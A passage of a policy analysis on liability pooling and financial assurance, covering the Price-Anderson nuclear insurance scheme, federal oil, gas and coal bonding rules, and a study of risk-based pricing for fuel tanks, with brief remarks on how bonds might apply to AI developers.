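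Suppose an accident does $3 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners split the remaining $2.5 billion equally across 95 reactors, paying about $26.3 million for each. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same amount per reactor as owners who were not at fault. A company with ten reactors pays $263 million.

Owners can spread the payments over several years. Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary-Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023) gives the yearly maximum as $24.7 million per reactor. In the $3 billion example, owners would pay $24.7 million per reactor in the first year and $1.6 million in the second. The yearly maximum protects weaker owners, but if victims needed the whole $15 billion, they would wait more than six years for the last of it.

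No accident has cost more than a site policy could pay, so nobody knows how well the retrospective layer would work. In *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress drafted for the NRC, Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) examined owners' accounts and concluded that owners could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year. Today's yearly maximum is near the bottom of that range. If some owners defaulted, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the insurers' pool that administers the scheme, would advance up to $30 million for one accident and then recover it with interest. The maximum advance is only slightly more than one reactor's payment for one year.

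### How the government withdrew

In 1957 private insurers offered $60 million of cover, four times the most they had ever offered another American industry. The government promised another $500 million, and the law capped liability at the $560 million total. In 1965 Congress decided to cut the federal promise by a dollar for every dollar that private cover rose above $60 million.

A year later it made claims easier to win, with a rule close to strict liability. After a severe release of radiation, victims have to prove their loss and that the release caused it, but not that anyone was at fault.

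Congress added retrospective premiums in 1975. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, which brought private funding above $560 million and in practice ended the federal indemnity for large reactors. ANI's site policies paid up to $160 million at the time, which implies that retrospective premiums would have supplied the other $400 million, or about $5 million per reactor. Congress later raised the maximum premium, and since 2005 the law has required an inflation adjustment every five years. The latest adjustment, in 2023, raised the maximum from $131 million to $158 million per reactor.

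In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The expiry date matters only for new reactors, because existing ones keep their protection for as long as they operate.

### A flat charge for good and bad operators

A reactor's retrospective premium doesn't depend on how well it is run or on its size, so a 100-megawatt reactor owes as much as one ten times larger. The Atomic Energy Act tied the fee for the old federal indemnity to a reactor's thermal power, so larger reactors paid more, but that fee didn't reward careful owners either.

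A reactor below 100 megawatts owes no retrospective premium. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, or 462 megawatts in total. The plant would need no more than $74 million of private cover, and the government would pay for damage above that up to the original $560 million limit. The exposure base is the number of reactors above a size threshold, so a plant developer can avoid the premium by building several small units.

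The charge gives owners only a weak incentive to reduce risk. If, for illustration, a reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $3 billion accident, the expected cost to the retrospective layer would be $2.5 million a year, but an owner with no other reactors would bear only about $26,000 of it. Halving the probability would save the whole group $1.25 million a year and that owner $13,000. A safety measure that did this for $200,000 would be worthwhile for the industry but, considering this charge alone, a loss for the owner. An owner of ten reactors would save about $132,000, still less than the measure's cost.

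The arrangement gives owners a reason to care how other companies run their plants, since any of them could leave the rest with a bill. Friedman's shared-liability plan for AI developers has the same structure. In both cases, though, the incentive is diluted because it is spread across all the companies, unless they pool their efforts and pay someone to inspect everyone.

### How insurers rate a plant

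Care affects the liability charge only through the premium for the site policy. ANI had 23 member insurance companies in 2019, each with a fixed share of every loss, and no other pool writes nuclear liability insurance in the United States. Arceneaux and colleagues list what its underwriters consider for each reactor:

- type
- use, such as power generation or research
- thermal power
- location, including population, property values, earthquakes and weather
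- containment, the structure that holds radioactive material in after an accident
- operating history

A reactor's power and location usually affect its premium most. A reactor near a city costs more to insure than the same reactor in open country because an accident would do more damage. The premium therefore depends more on the size of the possible loss than on its probability. Operating history is the only listed factor that improves when an owner runs an existing plant more carefully.

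American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an insurance pool, raises or lowers each reactor's premium based on its operating history, comparing its radioactive releases, regulatory record and abnormal events with those of all the other reactors ANI insures. According to Trout, ANI also inspects a site and then sets an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* says the pool's engineers also recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less damaging.

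Trout reports that the rating factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an inspectorate that the industry set up for itself after Three Mile Island. This is some evidence that the engineers can tell a safe plant from a dangerous one, particularly as INPO usually keeps its index private. However, American Nuclear Insurers says that its engineers keep in close contact with both organisations to avoid duplicating work, so the three assessments may share the same information and mistakes. No one can check the assessments against a record of accidents either.

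The rating also affects very little money. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour would take in $960,000 on a day at full output, so the annual premium is little more than one day's sales. An owner would lose more from a two-day shutdown than from a surcharge that doubled the premium, so owners have much stronger reasons than the premium to avoid trouble at a plant.

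### Refunds for the whole industry

If claims stay low, ANI returns part of the premium to policyholders after ten years. The refund comes from a reserve that holds about 75 percent of each premium and can otherwise be used only for claims and claims-handling expenses. The remaining 25 percent pays for inspections, commissions, taxes, administration and profit. The insurers also keep the reserve's investment income, which provides about half of what they earn from these risks.

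In July 2018 ANI returned just over $53 million, or 92 percent of the reserve premiums that policyholders had paid in 2008. The refund on 1989 premiums was 21 percent, and the average for premiums from 1957 to 2008 was 62 percent.

The refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so a plant with a spotless record doesn't earn a larger one. Refunds probably also weaken the effect of the risk rating. Suppose ANI adds a 20 percent surcharge, or $220,000, to a poorly run plant's premium. If it makes refunds in proportion to what each owner paid, and returns 92 percent of the reserve as it did in 2018, the owner gets back about $152,000 of the surcharge ten years later. The remaining penalty is about $68,000 plus the lost interest.

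Refunds help insurers and their customers because nobody knows the right price for insuring against a very rare accident. ANI can charge a cautious premium and correct it later with a refund. A regulator could use refunds in any levy on a risk with little loss history, and could also tie them to each firm's own record. Refunds would, however, leave less money in the common reserve.

### The bill for the plant itself

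The Three Mile Island accident did far more financial damage to the plant's owner than to its neighbours. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who evacuated and later compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They also settled a class action for economic losses, and the last litigation ended in 2003. The total was about $71 million, with $42 million for compensation and $29 million for expenses. The insurers had about twice that available at the time, $140 million, so they did not need retrospective premiums. Cleaning up the reactor took about twelve years and cost some $973 million.

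After the accident the NRC began requiring operators to carry insurance for cleaning up the plant, now at least $1.06 billion at each reactor site. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the companies it insures, is the only provider. It took over this business after ANI stopped selling property cover directly in the late 1990s. AM Best, a credit rating agency, rates NEIL's financial strength as excellent but warns that two losses at the full policy limit would put it under stress.

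NEIL also carries some of the liability risk. In 2019 ANI passed 27 percent of the exposure under each site policy to NEIL, or about $122 million of a full loss at the $450 million limit then in force. Reactor owners therefore back a substantial part of the private cover through their own mutual, in addition to the retrospective premiums. ANI's members in turn provide cover for NEIL's property risks, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*.

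A mutual has reason to want accurate ratings because its members pay for one another's mistakes. It also has access to engineers who know the technology, which is part of why Trout suggests a mutual for AI developers. INPO lets the nuclear industry act on that interest in accuracy by inspecting plants independently of the NRC. But INPO depends on companies that each want a good report, and outsiders usually can't see the results.

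### Reading accident odds from premiums

Trout argues that insurers have priced nuclear risk successfully. His main evidence is a comparison of two estimates of how often serious core damage occurs. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated 1 in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) derived its estimate from insurance prices, which Trout reports as roughly 1 in 400. According to Trout, a 1992 NRC study of actual accidents shows that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

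The government made its estimate by listing the events that could start an accident and following each one through a tree of possible failures. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, objects that nobody can be sure such a list is complete, and that anything missing from it makes the estimate too low. An insurer can allow for unforeseen accidents by charging more.

Wood describes an earlier attempt to estimate the probability of an accident from insurance premiums. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, gave evidence at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers then charged $1,000 a year for each $1 million of cover between $40 million and $95 million. Expenses took 42 percent, which left $580 for losses. An insurer that expected at least to break even must have put the chance of paying out the $1 million at no more than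 580 in a million, or about 1 in 1,700, a year. The insurers charged much more per million for smaller losses, and Wood calculates that their rate for a loss the size of Three Mile Island implied a probability of about 1 in 1,060.

The accident came after about 500 reactor-years. Wood infers from the Reactor Safety Study that an accident causing that much damage should happen once in 33,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of one within the first 500 is 1.5 percent. At the insurers' rate of 1 in 1,060, it is about 38 percent. The accident is therefore strong evidence against the government's figure of 1 in 33,000, though a single accident can't show that the insurers were right.

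The 1981 estimate is less impressive than Trout suggests, because it used prices from after the accident. By then, dividing one accident by the 500 or so reactor-years would have given a similar answer. Chernick and colleagues produced the estimate while studying a fund to pay for dismantling closed plants. They compared NEIL's policies with others labelled "ANI/P", probably ANI's property cover. If so, the figure of 1 in 400 largely reflects what insurers charged to cover damage to plants rather than harm to the public.

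The record since then supports lower estimates. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another accident of that kind. At a rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year, about ten would have been expected, and the chance of none would be less than 1 in 20,000. Owners and regulators improved safety after 1979, so the older figure may still have been reasonable for the reactors of its day. But a levy still based on it would have overcharged the industry for decades.

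Arceneaux and colleagues estimate a 5 percent probability of core damage over ten years. If this refers to the whole fleet, as the size of the estimate suggests, it works out to about 1 in 19,000 reactor-years, almost exactly the 1975 figure. Both the methods and the plants have improved since 1975, but the similarity is a reason for some caution about the new estimate.

### What today's price implies

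A premium of $1.1 million for $500 million of cover is 0.22 percent of the amount insured. If the whole premium went towards full losses, the insurers would break even with one such loss in about 455 years. Their estimate of the annual probability of a full loss should therefore be no higher than 0.22 percent, and it is probably a good deal lower.

Premiums also cover inspections, brokers, taxes and smaller claims. If expenses take 42 percent of the premium, as Denenberg estimated, the break-even rate is one full loss in about 780 years. Insurers also want to be paid for accepting a risk they can't measure, and Wood notes that a joint pool may earn more than a competitive market would allow. Refunds lower the price. If ANI returned 92 percent of the reserve, as it did in 2018, the owner's net premium would be about $341,000, which corresponds to one full loss in roughly 1,470 years, ignoring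 interest. The loss rate implied by the same policy therefore varies by a factor of three, depending on what one subtracts from the premium.

These figures also can't be compared directly with the estimates of core damage. Three Mile Island damaged a reactor core but cost the liability insurers $71 million, far less than $500 million. The 455 is close to the 400 in the 1981 estimate only by coincidence.

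Trout offers another test, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. He says insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 percent, and that a lower share suggests overpricing. ANI collected about $2.52 billion in premiums from 1957 to 2017 and had paid about $522 million in claims and expenses by the end of 2018, a ratio of 21 percent before refunds. One extra loss of $450 million would have raised it to 39 percent. Sixty years of claims are not enough to tell whether ANI charged too much or charged the right amount for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

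Actuaries have acknowledged this problem in their formulas. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an account of how insurers rated cover for nuclear plants, describes a plan that gave full weight to the record of ordinary losses. The plan gave no weight to the record of very large losses until premiums over a 20-year period exceeded $12 million. The weight then started at 5 percent and never rose above 50 percent.

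Trout also takes the insurers' willingness to keep more of the risk as a sign of growing confidence. ANI's members kept 31 percent of the exposure in 1998 and 66 percent in 2019. But as Trout notes, the maximum cover has hardly grown after inflation. The $60 million available in 1957 was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million that ANI offered in 2019. Several members also left over fears of terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, and another left after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Insurers seem comfortable with a limited share of nuclear risk, but that does not show they can price the worst accidents, which no private insurer has offered to cover.

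### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics object that reactor owners don't have to pay for the worst accidents they might cause. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates that owners had made, when renewing their licences, of the most expensive accident at various plants. The costs outside the plant ranged from about $6 billion to $56.8 billion. At the top end, roughly $40 billion would fall outside today's limit of $16.3 billion.

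The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the Fukushima accident caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a combined liability limit of $47.8 billion, because owners would owe retrospective premiums for each reactor.

The value of the subsidy depends on how likely a severe accident is. If an accident that left $40 billion in damages unpaid had a probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fair charge for the missing cover would be about $4 million a year for each reactor, several times the current premium. At 1 in a million, it would be about $40,000. People who accept the same damage estimates can therefore still disagree about whether the subsidy is large or trivial.

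Reitze and Rowe (1987) criticised the arrangement then in place as offering "only the illusion of coverage". They argued that if insurers would not provide enough cover, electric utilities should create their own compensation fund. Congress had already gone partway with retrospective premiums, but it required owners to pay into the fund only after an accident and kept the cap on their contributions.

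Supporters reply that, in return, victims get money quickly, one federal court handles their claims, and they don't have to prove fault after a severe accident. Without the pool, victims could collect only from one company's assets and insurance, which could easily total less than $16.3 billion. American cover, at $13.4 billion in 2019 dollars, also exceeded the private funds available in the next ten countries combined.

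This is a good argument for the pool but a weaker one for the cap, because Congress could keep the retrospective premiums and still allow victims to sue the owner at fault for the rest. ANI answers that suppliers would then each want their own insurance, which would use up the limited amount insurers are willing to provide. Power companies and equipment makers have also told Congress that they probably wouldn't take part in the industry without a cap. They may be right, but a business that needs the public to bear its largest losses is receiving a subsidy, whether or not it is worthwhile. Supporters also point out that the Act has cost taxpayers very little so far, but almost any promise to pay for an accident costs little until the accident happens.

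According to Wood, Congress passed the Act because it believed that the nuclear risk was small and that owners would run their plants just as safely however small their liability. He doubts both beliefs. If the second were correct, the cap would not make plants less safe, but charging owners more for dangerous plants would not make them safer either.

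## How are environmental bonds set, and why do they often fall short?

Unlike deposit insurance or a nuclear liability pool, an environmental bond covers a cost that is almost certain to arise, since nearly every oil well eventually has to be plugged. The main uncertainty is whether the company that owes the money will still be able to pay. Many bonds are far too small to cover the cleanup if it can't. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (2019) that the government held an average of $2,122 in bonds for each oil or gas well on federal land in 2018, while even a low-cost cleanup typically cost about $20,000 per well.

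### Who pays if the firm fails

The regulator sets the amount of the bond and releases it after approving the finished work. At a well, the work includes plugging the hole, removing equipment and restoring the land. A mining company refills and replants its pit, and a landfill operator caps the site and monitors it. Decades may pass between posting a bond and getting it back. (Catastrophe bonds, which investors buy to take on insurers' risks, are a different instrument.)

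Firms can offer several kinds of proof, and they differ most when the firm goes bankrupt.

| Form of assurance | What backs it | Who bears the loss if the firm fails |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A guarantee that the firm buys from an insurer | The insurer |
| Letter of credit | A bank's promise to pay the regulator on demand | The bank |
| Cash, certificates of deposit or Treasury securities | Money the regulator holds or can seize | The firm's owners and other creditors, who cannot reach the money |
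| Parent guarantee | The parent company's promise | The parent, or the public if the parent fails too |
| Self-bond | The firm's own promise, accepted because it looks financially strong | The public |

Whatever form the guarantee takes, the public may have to pay any costs above the guaranteed amount. A surety normally has the right to recover from the firm whatever it pays out, so a solvent firm gains nothing by leaving the surety to pay.

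Risk affects what a firm pays for its surety bond much more than it affects the size of the bond. GAO notes that the premium varies with the amount of the bond and the operator's finances. According to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), a proposed rule for offshore oil and gas, on average 0.24 percent of companies that the rating agency S&P rated BBB− defaulted each year between 1981 and 2020, compared with 1.21 percent of those rated BB− and 8.73 percent of those rated B−. If every default led to a full claim, a surety's expected loss on a $145,000 bond would be about $350 a year for a company rated BBB−, $1,750 for one rated BB− and $12,700 for one rated B−. A surety may also demand collateral from weaker firms, which ties up their cash.

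Surety bond prices depend on the firm's credit, so a careful operator with weak finances can pay more than a careless one with strong finances. The surety considers carelessness only if it makes a claim more likely or more expensive.

Regulators usually set the bond at the estimated cost of the clean-up, as the federal surface-mining law of 1977 requires for coal mines, or at a fixed legal minimum. A bond for the full cost has a great advantage over a premium because the regulator doesn't need to know how likely the firm is to fail. The surety has to work that out, and it loses its own money if it is wrong. A fixed minimum loses most of this advantage unless it rises with clean-up costs.

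### Minimums from the 1950s

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) oversees oil and gas wells on federal land. Until 2024, its minimum bonds were $10,000 for all of an operator's wells on one lease, $25,000 for all its wells in one state and $150,000 for all its wells nationwide. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, dates the first amount to 1960 and the other two to 1951. Adjusted for inflation, they would have been about $66,000, $198,000 and $1.19 million by 2018, but 82 percent of bonds that year were still at the unadjusted minimum.

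The minimums also did not vary with the number of wells a bond covered. A statewide bond covered 49 wells on average, and the largest number under any one bond was 6,654. The nationwide minimum comes to about $23 per well when spread over that many wells. Wells have also become deeper. One BLM field office assumes that plugging costs $10 per foot, which implies $37,000 for a well of average depth in 1950, $60,000 for one in 2008 and $100,000 for a newer well 10,000 feet deep.

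GAO compared bonds with the cost estimates that the BLM files when an operator goes bankrupt. It used the 25th percentile, about $20,000 per well, as a low-cost case and the 75th percentile, about $145,000, as a high-cost one. About 84 percent of bonds, covering 99.5 percent of the wells, were too small even for the low-cost case. Fewer than 1 percent of bonds would have been enough in the high-cost case. GAO could not tell whether bankrupt operators' wells were typical, and it could match only about 80 percent of wells to a bond. But the gap is so wide that neither problem is likely to change the conclusion.

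If all 96,199 wells had been low-cost ones, cleaning them up would have cost about $1.9 billion, and the BLM held $204 million. The public would not have had to pay the whole difference, because many operators do clean up their wells. The BLM's list of orphaned wells, those with no liable owner and too small a bond, had only 296 entries in April 2019. That list was probably far from complete. Taxpayers for Common Sense cites a recent estimate by the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, a body representing oil-producing states, of at least 15,913 known orphaned wells. At the BLM's average clean-up cost of $71,000, those wells would cost about $1.1 billion. (The figure of hundreds of billions in Utah Public Radio's *Lower oil and gas bonds on federal land could cost taxpayers billions* (2026) seems to be a mistake, since the report itself gives about 16,000 wells and the same average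 cost.)

A small bond also gives operators little incentive to clean up. An operator that spends $20,000 cleaning up a well to recover a $2,122 bond is almost $18,000 worse off than one that walks away, unless the government can make the one that walked away pay. GAO points out that operators would have more reason to finish the work promptly if the bond grew with each new well and shrank with each one cleaned up.

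BLM officials can raise a bond above the minimum, up to the estimated clean-up cost plus any royalties and penalties owed. They score operators on factors such as wells idle for at least seven years, drilling without approval and breaches of clean-up rules. An operator that has failed to clean up a well on time must post at least the full estimated clean-up cost of a new well. This scoring is the closest thing to a risk rating in federal well bonds, but it had little effect on bond amounts, as four-fifths of bonds were at the minimum.

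### The 2024 increase and the plan to undo it

In April 2024 the BLM raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, and abolished nationwide bonds. Even these amounts would not have covered the average operator's wells. A $500,000 bond spread over 49 wells provides about $10,200 for each, roughly half the low-cost estimate.

Most operators have not had to comply yet. They originally had until June 2026 to increase existing statewide bonds. In December 2025, the Bureau of Land Management's *Federal Onshore Oil and Gas Statewide Bonds; Extension of Phase-In Deadline* moved that date to June 2027, which is also the deadline for existing lease bonds. The bureau's *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases* explains that the extra year gives operators relief while the agency considers further deregulation.

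In June 2026 the agency proposed to restore the old minimums of $10,000 and $25,000. For a bond covering 49 wells, the $25,000 statewide minimum would provide about $510 per well. The agency also asked whether it should bring back nationwide bonds, which covered an average of 295 wells and provided $671 per well, according to 2024 BLM figures cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense. The comment period closed on August 24.

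The Bureau of Land Management's proposal, *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), argues that high minimum bonds tie up capital and reduce drilling. It says many small operators lack the credit to buy larger bonds at reasonable rates. It accepts that lower minimums could weaken operators' incentive to clean up, but relies on officials to review each bond at least every five years and raise it where necessary.

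The BLM's history is a reason to doubt that reviews will be enough. The agency adopted a five-year review cycle in 2013, but most bonds were still at the minimum five years later. The current policy is stricter. It standardizes scoring, sets deadlines and requires a full-cost bond from any operator with more than half its wells idle. But officials would have to justify thousands of increases one by one, whereas a higher minimum applies to every operator automatically.

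The BLM has a better argument on cost. WORC, which is campaigning against the proposal, quotes the agency's economic analysis in *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*. The BLM estimates that the lower minimums would save operators $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year and cost the agency and the public $1.3 million to $3.0 million. On those figures, high bonds are an expensive way to guard against the minority of operators who default. But the comparison leaves out the harm from wells that stay unplugged longer, which the BLM expressed only as 1,440 to 2,400 days of environmental impacts a year.

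A shared fund might protect the public more cheaply, because operators would together pay for the clean-ups that fall to the government instead of each posting security for its own. GAO suggested that Congress let the BLM charge operators for the cost of orphaned wells. The Canadian province of Alberta has such a fund, financed by levies on oil and gas companies, but it has relied increasingly on government loans.

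In September 2026 New Mexico's State Land Office raised the minimum bond on state land to $150,000, from between $10,000 and $25,000, according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026). The office can demand more from a company with a record of unaddressed spills or other violations, so the amount depends partly on how carefully the company operates. Industry groups say the office lacks the authority to do this, and the office has asked a court to rule that it has that authority. The new minimum may still be low, because a 2025 report by the state legislature's finance committee put the cost of plugging 1,400 wells at $700 million to $1.6 billion, or at least $500,000 per well.

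### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

Federal coal rules avoid the problem of outdated minimums by requiring the bond to match the estimated cost of restoring the mine. But they allow a financially healthy company to self-bond, or guarantee the amount itself, so a bond for the full cost may have no outside money backing it.

Self-bonding failed when demand for coal fell and several of the largest producers got into trouble together. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. All three had self-bonded. Once a company is clearly in trouble, the regulator can demand a surety bond, but by then sureties charge a high price or require a lot of collateral. If the company can't provide it, the regulator may have to close the mines that earn the money for restoration. The FDIC faced a similar choice with weak banks.

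The law professors Joshua Macey and Jackson Salovaara estimated in 2019 that four of the largest US coal producers had used Chapter 11 reorganisation bankruptcy to avoid about $1.9 billion of clean-up obligations since 2012. Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with surety bonds when they left bankruptcy, so the public avoided the worst outcome at their mines, but until then regulators had little security during the months when they were most likely to need it.

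A parent guarantee has the same weakness if the parent depends on the same business as its subsidiary. Self-bonds and parent guarantees cost little because no outsider has to risk money, but this also means no outsider has a reason to check whether the company can pay.

### Credit ratings offshore

Taking down an offshore platform and plugging its wells can cost far more than the same work on land. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) estimates routine clean-up liabilities in federal waters at $35 billion to $41 billion. It requires a basic bond from every company and can demand supplemental security from those it considers likely to default. In 2015, GAO found that bonds and other security covered less than 8 percent of an estimated $38.2 billion in liabilities, mainly because regulators had waived the supplemental requirement for so many companies.

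Under a rule issued in 2024, a company would owe no supplement if it or a co-owner had an investment-grade credit rating (BBB− or better), or if the oil and gas left under its lease was worth at least three times the clean-up cost. BOEM expected the rule to bring in $6.9 billion of new security.

The credit rating is a risk rating like those used for banks, but it measures the chance that a company will fail to pay its debts, not how safely it drills. Default risk is mostly the right thing to measure here, since the platform has to come down however well the company ran it. The rating is applied as a single cut-off, so a company just above the line posts nothing extra and one just below it may owe the full supplement.

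In March 2026 the bureau proposed lowering the cut-off to BB−. Using default rates updated to 2024, it calculated that the yearly chance of default at the cut-off would rise from 0.21 to 0.87 percent, which it called acceptable. The bureau argues that a one-year rate is appropriate because it checks companies' finances at least annually and can demand security at any time. But if a company's yearly chance of default stayed at 0.87 percent, it would have about an 8 percent chance of defaulting within ten years, and platforms often stand for longer than that. A company whose rating falls may also no longer be able to afford the security, as happened with the coal companies.

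The second change would lower the amount of security required. Officials use past clean-up costs to produce three estimates for each facility, each named after the probability that it will cover the bill. The 2024 rule uses P70, which should be enough 70 percent of the time. The proposal uses P50, which would be too low for about half of facilities. Security meant to protect taxpayers needs to cover more than the typical case, because the public may have to pay the excess when a bankrupt company's bill exceeds its bond, while a bond that proves too large goes back to its owner. This applies even if P50 is the fairest forecast, which it may well be, and small operators told the bureau that it was closest to their own estimates.

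The third change would waive the supplement when a previous owner of the lease has a strong enough rating. The law holds former owners liable for structures that existed when they sold, so the government can often turn to a large oil company after a small one fails. According to the bureau, extra security here mainly protects the former owner, and sellers have begun to demand their own bonds or trust funds from buyers. This liability gives sellers a reason to choose competent buyers, much as reactor owners have a reason to care how other companies run their plants. However, it does not cover anything built after the sale, and the government can rely on it only if the former owner is still solvent when the work is due.

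Together the changes would reduce the burden on companies by about $6.2 billion, or nine-tenths of what the 2024 rule was supposed to add. That rule took effect in June 2024, but the government never fully implemented it, according to Mondaq's *BOEM Proposed Rule Includes Significant Changes To 2024 Financial Assurance Regulations*. Industry groups and several states sued, and in April 2025 a court paused the case while officials reconsidered the rule. The comment period on the replacement closed on May 15, 2026, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*. The Interior Department has since decided to merge its two offshore bureaus (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*), so a different agency may administer the final rule.

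### Could a bond cover harm from AI?

In principle, a regulator that required AI developers to post a bond for the full cost of a catastrophe would not have to estimate its probability, which is one of the hardest tasks in charging them for risk.

A bond has to be as large as the harm it covers, even when that harm is very unlikely. For either of the two firms in the earlier example, a cash bond for the full $10 billion loss would cost $500 million a year if capital costs 5 percent. That is 50 times the safer firm's expected annual loss and 10 times the riskier firm's. A well operator also pays to tie up money, but for a bill it will almost certainly have to pay eventually. A surety bond would cost less than cash if an insurer would write one, but the insurer would have to estimate the probability of the harm, which a cash bond lets the regulator avoid.

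No one has a good estimate of the harm an AI catastrophe would cause, because there is no record comparable to the one for oil and gas wells. Engineers can estimate the cost of plugging a well from its depth and location, and regulators can check those estimates against thousands of completed pluggings.

It is also unclear when the regulator should return an AI developer's bond. An inspector can confirm that a company has plugged a well, but a model could still cause harm years after its developer stops offering it if others have copies.

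A bond might work better for a narrower duty, such as withdrawing a model safely or responding to an incident, though this is an inference from oil and gas cases, whose rules do not cover AI. Developers eventually retire most of their models, much as operators plug their wells, and the work can be listed and priced. It might include shutting off access, securing or deleting the developer's copies, preserving records for investigators and keeping enough staff for these tasks. If the work would cost $50 million, a cash bond would cost the developer about $2.5 million a year. Incident response is less certain to be needed, but a regulator could still price it by asking specialist firms what they would charge to be on call.

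Such a bond would be most useful if a developer went bankrupt. Its creditors might want to sell the model to the highest bidder, and its staff might leave before anyone had secured the copies. The regulator would need money that creditors could not reach, which rules out self-bonds and makes parent guarantees doubtful. It would also need legal power to take control of the model, since money alone would not stop a sale. The bond should rise with the number of models and with costs, to avoid repeating the BLM's experience.

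The bond would not pay victims of a catastrophe, and it would do little to deter a developer from risking one. It also could not guarantee the withdrawal of a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

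## Does charging firms by risk make them safer?

Few of the charges described so far vary enough with a firm's conduct to test whether risk pricing changes behaviour. The closest thing to an experiment is *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), which compared leaks from petrol stations' underground fuel tanks in three neighbouring American states. One state switched from a flat fee to private insurance with risk-based premiums, and its leaks fell by more than 20 percent relative to the other two.

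### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that provided it. Owners in such funds typically paid $100 a year per tank, and a tax on motor fuel supplied most of the money. The fee was the same for an old steel tank likely to corrode as for a new double-walled one.

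By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. One large insurer's 2004 list prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 percent.

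| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched in 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At $125,000 per clean-up, that saved about $400 million.

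The size of the effect depends on how the two states are compared, because Michigan started with more leaks. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 instead of 2.56. On that basis, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

The premiums were big enough to affect when owners replaced their tanks. Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing forward a typical $100,000 project by a year cost the owner about $2,700. A station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save almost $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, but would have saved nothing under the state fund.

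About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. They cut the number of tanks they had by 16 percent, while similar stations in Illinois hardly changed theirs. The other half came from stations that closed. The two states lost nearly the same share of their stations, but those that closed in Michigan had been more prone to leaks, so the premiums seem to have influenced which stations closed more than how many.

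The study's main weakness is that only one state switched, so something else in Michigan could explain part of the result. Michigan also had older tanks, and a federal deadline in December 1998 forced owners everywhere to upgrade or close old ones, so Michigan may have been due for more improvement anyway. But the gap between Michigan and Illinois began to close in 1996, well before the deadline. Privately insured owners might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because owners who failed to report a leak faced fines of $11,000 a day and inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank. Nine more states had closed their funds by 2007, and the researchers suggested repeating the study there.

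The switch also raised the average price owners paid and let insurers turn them away. In 1997, one of three insurers refused to cover a typical bare-steel system from 1975. State funds could in principle withhold money from owners who broke the technical rules, but a federal official told the researchers that they did not always do so, because the leak would then stay in the ground. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from these changes rather than from pricing by risk.

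### A fixed charge per barrel

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has the same basic design as the old state tank funds. Congress finances it with a fixed charge per barrel of oil that isn't adjusted for each firm's risk.

A flat charge per barrel of oil raises money for clean-ups, but a company that spills oil every year pays the same rate as one that has never had a spill. The charge also has little effect on the amount of oil that companies handle, since a charge of 10 cents, for example, would be only about 0.14 percent of the price of a $70 barrel.

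The Michigan study gives a rough idea of how much prevention is lost under such a levy. The loss is probably smaller for oil spills, because US law also holds the company responsible for a spill liable for the damage, up to a limit. Tank owners had less to lose because the state funds paid for their leaks.

### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

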